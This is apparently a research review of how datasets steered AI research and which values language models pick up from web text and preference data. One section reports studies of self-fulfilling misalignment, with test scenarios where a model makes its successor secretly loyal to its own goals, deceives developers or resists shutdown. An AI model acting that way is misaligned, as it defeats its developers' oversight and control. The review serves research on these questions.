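Speech researchers worked with newspaper text that they could get cheaply, and vision researchers switched to neural networks soon after ImageNet appeared. Over the same decades, computers became much faster, government agencies ran contests, and technology companies hired many of the researchers. Any of these might have produced similar changes even if the data had little effect.

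### How many datasets researchers share

For years, many machine-learning researchers took their test data from the UCI repository, a public collection that David Aha started in 1987. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) counted how many papers did so at ICML, a leading conference, in 2011. Of 148 papers with experiments, 55 (37%) used data from the repository, and 34 (23%) used only repository data, artificial data or both. Only one paper interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.

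Two of the repository's best-known datasets describe irises and mushrooms. The statistician Ronald Fisher published the iris data, measurements of 150 flowers, in 1936. The mushroom data describes imaginary specimens based on a field guide. Wagstaff saw no sign that all the work on these datasets had affected botany or mycology. Researchers have also used medical data about Pima women in Arizona as a practice problem thousands of times. Paullada and colleagues cite the historian Joanna Radin, who found that taking part in medical research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity in the Pima community.

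Wagstaff also thought that the repository had drawn too much effort towards classification and regression, and had left young researchers with little practice in formulating problems. This was an expert's impression, based partly on informal conversations. In 1993, Robert Holte had found firmer evidence of an effect on methods. On most of the datasets in common use, the best rule based on a single column was about as accurate as the rules most learning programs produced, so a more sophisticated method had little room to show an advantage.

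Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured reuse across the whole field. They relied on Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to datasets and tasks, and their main sample covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = (average difference between two datasets' numbers of uses) / (2 × average number of uses)

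The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. Suppose they use one dataset seven times and three others once each. Three of the six possible pairs differ by 6 uses and the other three by 0, so the average difference is 3. Dividing that by twice the average number of uses, 2.5, gives G = 3/5 = 0.6. The median task also had a coefficient of 0.6 in 2020. After adjusting for each task's size and age, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though by less in language research.

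A shortage of purpose-built data does not seem to explain why researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, yet researchers used a borrowed one 57.8% of the time. The borrowing rate was 71.9% in vision and only 27.4% in language. Researchers tested their systems on datasets developed for image generation in just 7.49% of papers on that task. These figures somewhat overstate how often researchers took the convenient option, because they count an old dataset with new labels as borrowed.

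In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch said that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one so that others take their paper seriously. This gives the makers of famous datasets considerable influence. In one sample collected by Koch's team, more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses involved datasets from twelve institutions, and one or two datasets usually accounted for most of an institution's share. According to *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* in Communications of the ACM, eight datasets each appeared more than 500 times in the papers the team collected, while most datasets appeared in fewer than ten.

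Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same catalogue to study 3,765 benchmarks. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all other language datasets together, and in vision the top 5% did. Part of this inequality comes from age, since older datasets have had longer to collect users. But even among datasets with first results in the same year, 2018, about a fifth accounted for half of the use (22% in language and 21% in vision).

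Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025, so researchers can't simply extend these counts to the present. More recent evidence is narrower. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of the 172 datasets in its sample of education research (67%) were reused. Winning a prize didn't guarantee popularity, since two prize-winning datasets appeared six times each but another appeared only once.

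*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of 56 benchmarks companies reported for 11 language models released between April 2025 and March 2026. For eight of the models, companies reported MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, or its harder successor. MMLU is partly a convenience dataset, since students collected its questions from free online sources such as practice exams. Companies report many other scores too, but *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that the benchmarks they highlight mostly cover science and mathematics, even when the benchmarks' makers claim to measure knowledge or reasoning in general.

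### Old algorithms and new datasets

Heavy use of a dataset does not show that it changed anything. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge, the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to show from timing that datasets had made a difference. For each of six famous results, he counted how many years earlier the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset had become available.

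| Result | Algorithm | Years since | Dataset | Years since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | hidden Markov model | 10 | *Wall Street Journal* articles read aloud | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
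| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari program, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross cautiously suggested that data may have been what was missing, because on average the algorithms had existed for 18 years before they succeeded, and success came within three years of the data becoming available. His individual cases support this less well than the averages do.

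He wrote that in 1994 programs reached human level at recognizing spontaneous speech, but in Richard Lippmann's comparison three years later they were still far worse than people on telephone conversations. Microsoft did not report matching professional transcribers on such conversations until 2016. It used newer neural networks and trained them largely on recordings that researchers had had for more than ten years, so the data came long before a good enough method.

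Hardware played a large part in the two IBM results. Deep Blue used the grandmaster games to help choose its opening moves, but it relied mainly on 480 special chess chips that together could examine about 200 million positions a second. Watson took about two hours to answer a question on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores to cut that to a few seconds.

Researchers had also changed the algorithms. Google's system translated whole phrases, whereas IBM's original method had worked word by word. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by more than half from 2012 to 2014 even though the pictures stayed the same, so that improvement must have come from better networks and more computing.

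The choice of dates also favours the conclusion. Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm from an early ancestor but Watson's documents from their latest update, although Wikipedia was ten years old by then. Atari games had run on ordinary computers since about 1996, and the 2013 release added a standard way for learning programs to play them. Using 2001 for Watson's data and 1996 for the games raises the average wait after the dataset from 2.7 to 7 years. That is still much shorter than the 18 years for algorithms, but the comparison depends on which start dates are used.

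He also chose only successes, which is a more basic problem. Ott and colleagues found that about half of their benchmarks had results at fewer than three points in time. Most of those datasets presumably led to no breakthrough. Successes would also tend to involve recent data even if data were never the obstacle, because researchers drop a dataset once programs have mastered it.

The same method could equally well show that hardware was what had been missing. In 2009, the year ImageNet appeared, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng showed that graphics processors could train neural networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet using graphics processors, won the ImageNet competition three years later.

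### Chips, contests and companies

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks went decades without suitable chips, until researchers began using graphics processors, which had been designed for video games. In 2012 Google needed 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion connections. The next year Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with graphics processors.

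Graphics processors explain the timing of neural networks' success better than the data alone can. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two of them. If an ordinary processor had been 70 times slower, training would have taken about a year. But a network of that size also needed a dataset as large as ImageNet. If both the processors and the dataset were necessary, a single success can't show how much each contributed.

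Hardware doesn't explain the other turns, though. Chips limit which methods are practical, but they have little to do with what a dataset contains, whether that is 120 breeds of dog, business news or a disproportionate number of men's faces.

Funders mainly affected the choice of tasks. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA's contests of the late 1980s put the agency in charge of choosing the problems, dividing them into tasks and setting the score. On this view, the *Wall Street Journal* was material for a contest that DARPA would have held anyway. DARPA probably would have made dictation a goal anyway, but price and supply better explain why dictation systems were trained on business news.

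Companies became more important later. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Several people they interviewed at large companies said that the firms' influence had focused the field on building ever larger networks. A scientist at Apple said that adding data and computing reliably yields some improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. Companies also paid for some of the shared data. Four of the eight most popular face recognition datasets in the study by Koch and colleagues had funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

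*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) tried to measure how the 2012 ImageNet result affected companies. It compared the number of papers large technology firms published at top AI conferences with an estimate of how many they would have published without that result. The estimate closely matched the actual number before 2012, but by 2019 the actual number was about 180 higher. However, the ImageNet result combined a dataset, a network and a way of using graphics processors, so the study doesn't show which of them attracted the companies.

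Researchers may also have built the data because they already wanted to go in that direction, as they did with ImageNet and FERET.

Effects that nobody wanted can help separate the influence of data from that of intentions. IBM's translation program turned "hear" into "bravo", and image networks identified cats by their fur. Both faults closely match accidental features of the data, and Robert Geirhos and colleagues reduced the second by changing only the pictures. The evidence that data shaped what systems learned is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it decided which problems researchers chose.

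### How benchmarks narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson estimated how often AI researchers published on different techniques from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the main alternatives, such as support vector machines and decision trees, stayed roughly level even as the field grew quickly. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

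They attribute this partly to the way researchers compete. If a paper has to beat the best published score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that achieved it. A new approach may need years of work before it can compete, and its inventor gets no credit in the meantime.

Researchers also changed what they report. Machine-learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. These curves showed when a method did well with 100 examples, even if another method overtook it at 100,000. Later papers mostly gave a table of final accuracies on a shared dataset, so methods no longer got credit for learning from little data. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks are hard to understand, which makes it harder to judge them by anything except their scores. Benchmarks thus favoured large networks,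 which in turn made researchers rely more on benchmarks.

The timing does not fit this explanation well. Koch and Peterson themselves describe many kinds of method flourishing alongside each other for 25 years after regular contests began in 1987, so benchmarks alone did not narrow the field. It narrowed only once one family of methods kept getting more accurate as researchers added data and computing power, which the other methods could not use as well.

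The narrowing may also not have been a mistake. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could not explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, replied that rejecting a successful method for lack of a theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light when they were lost elsewhere. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that the field's most dramatic progress came under this system. Nobody gave the neglected methods the same money and effort, so we don't know whether they would have done as well.

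Biologists have faced a similar choice with laboratory animals. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University worked with fruit flies because they are cheap and produce a new generation in about two weeks. In *Lords of the Fly* (1994), the historian Robert Kohler describes how the flies produced so many mutants that the group moved from questions about evolution and development to mapping genes. The flies changed what the group studied, but they also made a new science possible. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1997 that if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing, "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He thought computer chess had changed what AI researchers studied in this way, without a comparable gain in science.

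Convenience can also bias the choice of animal in a consistent direction. Jessica Bolker pointed out in 1995 that species that develop quickly in a laboratory tend to share other features, so they may be poor guides to slower-developing species. Datasets that are easy to collect also share features, such as coming from people who put their work or their pictures online. But biologists have a reason to expect some findings to carry over from flies to humans, because both inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. A dataset has no such link to the places where people will use an AI system, so researchers have to test whether results carry over.

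### Running the contest again with other pictures

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether the data decided which methods won. The leading ImageNet designs ranked in the same order on very different images.

Their dataset has 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures in each. They chose nouns that ImageNet does not include as categories and avoided groups of closely related ones, like ImageNet's dogs. They took the pictures from LAION-5B, using a program that compares texts to find the captions that best matched each noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network trained to tell whether a picture came from this dataset or ImageNet was right 97% of the time.

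Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine designs, ranging from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s, from scratch on the new pictures. They knew what ranking they might expect, and could have favoured it by tuning some designs more carefully than others. To prevent this, they fixed in advance how many settings to try for each design, and widened the search only if a network failed to train at all.

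The nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and the sizes of their relative improvements also matched. On ImageNet, the best design was right 85% of the time and AlexNet 57%, a ratio of 1.49. On ImageNot, the figures were about 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. Across all the designs, the correlation between the two sets of ratios was 0.99.

This is strong evidence that these designs did not owe their success to peculiarities of ImageNet, such as its dog pictures or careful labels. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that only scale and diversity may make ImageNet special as a benchmark. They add that an earlier study found less consistent rankings on smaller and older datasets, which fits the idea that scale mattered.

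But the experiment tested only designs that had already succeeded. Researchers had developed most of them to score well on ImageNet, and had presumably dropped many other ideas that did badly there. One of those might have beaten all nine designs on ImageNot. So although the experiment shows that ImageNet's winners would probably have been recognised as advances on other pictures, it can't show that researchers who had worked on other pictures from the start would have invented them.

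Both datasets also use the same task, giving one label to a photograph from the web, so an experiment comparing them can't detect whether the decision to work on that task steered the field. The choice of dataset still affected what the networks learned, since those pretrained on ImageNet adapted better to a small set of pictures of animals and vehicles than those pretrained on ImageNot.

### What a stronger test would need

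ImageNot varied the data while holding the methods fixed. To find out whether data steers researchers, someone would have to vary the data and observe what researchers do next. We can't learn this from counts of dataset use. Koch told AIhub that his team had measured how much researchers depend on a few datasets, but not whether the feared distortions were occurring.

The ideal test would compare tasks that gained a dataset with similar tasks that did not, for reasons unrelated to how promising the tasks were. Abhishek Nagaraj found such a case outside AI, in a 2022 study of maps from American satellites. Clouds and technical failures delayed the pictures of some regions, and neither depends on how much gold is in the ground. The rate of large gold discoveries in a region nearly doubled after it was mapped, which is good evidence that the maps influenced where companies looked.

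Attempts to do something similar for AI show how hard it is to find a fair comparison. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) estimated that deep learning raised the number of publications on language processing by 35%. This estimate assumes that the compared fields would have kept growing in parallel without deep learning, which is doubtful because most of them had not grown in parallel even between 2002 and 2011.

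Other events around the same time can also make the cause hard to identify. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) found that language-model researchers contributed more code to GitHub after Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023. But OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks later, and the study does not draw strong conclusions about cause.

Withdrawn datasets may offer a better test. Owners sometimes remove data for legal or privacy reasons unrelated to its scientific value, as happened to *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* in 2024. The data probably determined researchers' choice of problem if they then move to problems for which data remains available, and probably did not if they continue with the same problem using other data. The test would have to include a comparison with similar tasks whose data stayed online, and it would work only where the withdrawal stopped people from using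 the data. Researchers went on using copies of Microsoft's celebrity photographs after the company withdrew them.

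## Which values and behaviours does a model pick up from web text?

Researchers can test whether the web pages that pass a developer's filters affect a language model's values by training the model twice on different text and comparing the results. Values here are the considerations that regularly shape a model's answers when no single answer is correct. Researchers can't run a similar test on the 1990s to see how AI research would have developed using text from different newspapers.

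### Describing, imitating and acting on a value

A model can learn to describe a value such as honesty, for example by explaining why Quakers refused to swear oaths. It can learn to imitate people who hold the value, as when it continues a Quaker's diary in character. It can also act on the value when nobody has asked it to play a part, as when it gives a user unwelcome news.

Next-word prediction rewards description and imitation directly. A model that has absorbed what Quakers believe predicts an encyclopaedia article about them better, and one that has absorbed how they write predicts their diaries better. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, call the result a "mixture of personas", because the model can continue a text in the manner of any of its many authors. Their essay offers an argument and no experiment, but a simple formula captures the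 idea:

P(next word | text so far) = sum over personas of P(persona | text so far) × P(next word | persona, text so far)

Suppose someone on a forum asks whether to tell a friend that her business plan is bad. Blunt people answer yes 90% of the time and tactful people 20%. If blunt people write 30% of the replies, the model should predict a yes with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. On a page belonging to a club for plain speakers, blunt people might write 80% of the replies, and the same model should predict a yes with probability 76%.

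Training on forum text corrects the model's estimates of how common each persona is on forums. The training text doesn't include a new assistant's conversations with its users, so learning to predict that text doesn't determine which persona the model will adopt in those conversations.

A model's skill at describing people's values reveals little about how it behaves by default. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models how people in each country had answered successive rounds of a values survey. The models were good at reporting differences between countries but poor at reporting changes over time. A model can report what Swedes think about religion without favouring the Swedish view in its own advice.

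Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that learning a character and acting as that character are separate steps. They added comments by a principled first-person narrator to about a tenth of a model's pretraining documents. The comments improved the finished assistant's choices in moral dilemmas when the post-training answers were in the narrator's voice, but most of that benefit disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers to the same prompts.

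### Stories about AI

Web text includes portrayals of AI systems, which closely resemble an AI assistant. Some films show them killing astronauts, and some research papers describe them deceiving their developers. In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner warned of self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. A model trained on many accounts of such behaviour may learn to associate it with AI systems, and then produce it when a prompt tells the model that it is one.

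The proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which a model applies something from its training text that the prompt doesn't mention. Pretraining teaches a model facts, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that "powerful AIs are aligned" is also a claim it could learn from text. When a model has to continue the words "You are an AI assistant", it can draw on what it has read about how AI systems behave.

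Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, released in January 2026. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. They varied only the text about AI. One model received the unfiltered text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove about 9% of the pretraining data, including pages about AI in general and about fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Other models received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

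The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Choosing at random would give a misalignment score of 50%. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios, and the team held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The finished assistants were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

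| Text about AI | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | Assistant, covered questions | Assistant, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Bad examples in a last billion tokens | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
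| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Good examples in a last billion tokens | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Good examples had a large effect that survived post-training, no matter when the team added them. The effect of bad examples depended on when the team added them. When the team included them throughout pretraining, the finished assistant made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text, the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The assistant turned out worse only when the team added them late. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to suppress. However, they have no clear explanation for why the timing matters, and the model with bad examples throughout had already begun to improve during midtraining, while it was still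 receiving them.

The effects were also fairly narrow. The good examples hardly changed the base model's scores for traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. They also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in general.

### How far the result reaches

The models were small by current standards, and the team could afford only one training run for each condition, at about $35,000 a run. Post-training did not include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use heavily. More thorough training may achieve the same result without special documents. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of similar size, made misaligned choices on 7.7% of the covered questions, compared with 9.3% for the assistant trained on good examples.

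The synthetic documents were also far more concentrated than anything on the web, with about 2,800 for each covered question. They show what such text can do, but the model trained with AI text filtered out is better evidence of the effect of ordinary web pages. Removing those pages lowered the score on covered questions by 14 points before post-training but by only 6 afterwards. The 6-point drop can't all be attributed to removing frightening stories, because the blocklist also removed neutral pages about AI.

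Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety, so they reflect that literature's idea of bad conduct. When a base model is prompted with "You are an artificial intelligence", its choice of option may only reflect what AI systems do in its training texts. Testing the finished assistant comes closer to measuring default conduct, but choosing between two options is still different from deceiving someone during a task, and the models were too weak to be tested on that.

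### Models on a map of human opinion

To study values that concern people in general, researchers have mostly asked finished models the questions that pollsters ask people. The World Values Survey has covered a broad range of countries since the 1980s. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how the Inglehart–Welzel map reduces ten of the survey's indicators, including trust in others, national pride and the importance of God, to two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values.

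In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on this map, and all five were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to those of real people there in 71% to 81% of cases. The models could evidently imitate many cultures but leaned towards one by default.

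Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models, four of them from Chinese developers. All ten that answered enough questions to be placed fell in the self-expression half of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

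In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio exceeded 1. A friendlier or more combative tone in the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. This much noise makes it unsafe to say that one model is more Western than another, but it casts less doubt on the finding that they all lean the same way.

In both studies, researchers instructed the model to answer as a human being, often an "average" or "typical" one. These maps may therefore show the model's idea of an average person more than the considerations it applies when it advises someone.

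Using a different set of values can also produce a different map. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the same survey and scored the answers on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Most leading models lay outside the range of national populations. Most of them were closest to a human type that scores high on stimulation, power and independence. This type makes up about 10% of respondents and is concentrated in South America and Eastern Europe, so the result doesn't look much like a Western lean. However, the researchers had five language models decide which values each question measures, and all five assigned the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence seems the natural choice, since Schwartz defines it as care for people close to oneself.

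### Web text or later training?

Tao and colleagues attributed the lean to the composition of the training text, which is plausible because Common Crawl skews towards English. But the models they tested had also been post-trained, so their map can't separate the effect of the training text from that of post-training.

Comparing a base model with its finished version gives a better idea of which values came from web text. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, and to Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. For American politics at least, much of the familiar liberal lean apparently arrived after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also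 found that post-training changed the values of every model family they compared, but in different directions. It moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, and early Llama models in a very different direction.

Base models are hard to survey, however. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner showed in 2023 that models' answers to a US census survey depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. When they randomised the order, the answers became close to random. A base model may therefore have no stable opinions for post-training to change, and its apparent moderation may be partly noise.

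Web text supplies the opinions that a model can express and probably makes Western ones come more easily, while post-training strongly influences which of them the assistant gives by default. This evidence doesn't give a percentage for each stage's contribution. To measure that, someone would have to vary the web text and the post-training separately and survey every combination. *Alignment Pretraining* comes nearest to this, but it varied only text about AI and kept post-training the same.

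### Drifting back towards pretraining

Post-training might settle an assistant's values only for a time. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, in that further training pulls them back towards their pretraining habits. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. A dataset's size plays the part of stiffness:

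size of dataset × change in how well the model fits it ≈ the same for every dataset

Olmo 3 had about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training. Taken literally, the rule implies that a little further training would disturb what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The derivation relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main weakness.

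The team tested the idea on models with up to 13 billion weights. In one experiment, they saved copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning and trained each copy to imitate another. Later copies learned to imitate earlier ones more easily than the reverse, which the team calls resistance. But each later copy had already been in the earlier state, so it may just have been returning to a state it had recently left.

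In another experiment they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their original behaviour. This effect, called rebound, was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. The slowing suggests a pull towards pretraining. The speed of the decline is weaker evidence, because unsafe answers push a model towards unsafe behaviour whether or not it is elastic.

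Further training on harmless material is a cleaner test of whether post-training lasts. Minder and colleagues trained their finished assistants further on 60,000 chemistry examples, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the share stayed at about 2%. Post-training can evidently wear off even when nobody is trying to remove it, though the experiment doesn't show whether the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour or simply forgetting.

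Some researchers claim that certain values can be changed only by more pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift ten values in each of two small models, first with prompts, then with step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning. If nothing moved a value far enough, they classed it as locked in by pretraining. This happened in one case out of 20, the value of tradition in a Qwen model, but they did not show that more pretraining would have changed it. Fine-tuning moved the value by 0.227 on a scale from 0 to 1, just short of the threshold, which the other results suggest was about 0.25. In the other model, a Llama, fine-tuning moved the same value by 0.551.

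Minder and colleagues make the broader claim that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their 3-billion-weight models ranked truthfulness and justice highest when the narrator's comments appeared throughout pretraining. When the comments appeared only at the end, or not at all, the models ranked learning and creativity highest, even though post-training used the principled voice in every case. This is good evidence that one round of imitation on 300,000 short conversations was not enough to install those values. It is weak evidence about the far longer post-training of commercial models, which includes reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues' results also count against the idea that values must come early, since good examples in the last billion tokens worked about as well as ten times as many spread throughout training.

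### What people write down

People constantly state values such as honesty, kindness, fairness and freedom in sermons, school rules, company mission statements and opinion columns, so a model trained on web text almost certainly learns to describe them. There seems to be no published count of how often web pages state a value and how often they show someone acting on it, so we can only infer the difference from what people tend to write.

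Web text represents behaviour well when the behaviour consists of writing. People explain, argue, persuade, complain and help strangers with their code in writing, so a model can copy these acts directly. Holding back leaves much less text. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a forum question usually doesn't reply, so forums contain many confident answers and few admissions of ignorance. A person who keeps a secret publishes nothing about it. People seldom record that they let a colleague decide or patiently looked after a relative for ten years, and when they do, they usually summarise it in a sentence.

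The same probably applies to text about AI, since a computer that accepts being switched off doesn't make for a good film. Users have started to post their conversations with chatbots, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* notes that the default assistant increasingly reflects such pages. These conversations mostly show assistants being polite and useful, because few users put a chatbot in a position to give up power.

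Showing good conduct may not be enough to teach it, however. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to feature a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents that plainly described what an AI did in a dangerous situation and why. Much of a story is plot and scenery, and a small model may not be able to apply an example from a river journey to a task like designing its successor. But the plain documents also closely resembled the test questions, which gave them an advantage over the stories.

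## Which values do ready-made conversation and preference datasets teach?

Post-training needs so few examples that developers can write their own, but many projects reuse example answers and preference pairs that others have published. Their models may then learn the judgements of a few dozen paid raters, of strangers on a forum, or of another company's model.

### How a pair of answers trains a model

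*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of a preference pair in which someone asked two models who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source because political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

In the original method, developers use many such pairs to train a separate preference model, which gives each answer a score r. They adjust it until the scores predict people's choices:

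P(Ramaphosa answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ is the score of the Ramaphosa answer and r₂ the score of the Zuma answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The language model then learns by trial and error to write new answers that score highly.

A newer method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, needs no separate preference model. It uses the same formula but defines an answer's score as

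r = β × log(probability of the answer now / probability before this training).

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the Ramaphosa answer ten times as likely as before and the Zuma answer a tenth as likely. The scores are then +0.23 and −0.23, which gives a probability of 61%, and further training pushes it higher.

The rater marks which answer is better but not why. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, politer and more cautious, and training on this pair favours all four qualities. A model can learn which of them matter only if other pairs separate them, for instance by comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the method's presumptions that such pairs are a suitable basis for human values.

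### Who made the judgements

| Dataset | Contents | Who wrote the answers or stories | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 160,000 pairs | Anthropic's models | US crowdworkers |
| WildChat | about a million conversations | ChatGPT's models | nobody |
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts, four answers each | 17 language models | GPT-4 |
| Scruples | 32,000 personal stories | Reddit users | Reddit users |

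Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is named for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most of the workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and at an early stage about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data. For the helpful part, workers asked a model for help and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the worse answer, so the other one counts as preferred. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 pairs, workers and researchers agreed only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

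OpenAI also used few raters in the same period. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, agreed with each other 73% of the time.

To build WildChat, Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free use of ChatGPT to people who let them record and publish the conversations. Users wrote the questions and OpenAI's models wrote the answers, so a developer who fine-tunes a new model on WildChat trains it to imitate habits that OpenAI gave its models.

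Some preference pairs involve no human judgement. For Tülu 3, an open model, GPT-4o judged answers from a pool of 22 models, according to the RLHF Book, an online textbook. A simpler method, used for some of Olmo 3's preference data, has no judge and treats a larger model's answer as better than a smaller model's.

Another kind of preference pair comes from public websites where visitors compare two chatbots. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that these visitors, unlike raters in two other datasets, did not seem to prefer polite answers. They also barely favored answers that were less harmful or raised ethical considerations. One of the other two datasets was PRISM, which *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced to include more varied raters and more contested questions.

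### Verdicts from "Am I the Asshole"

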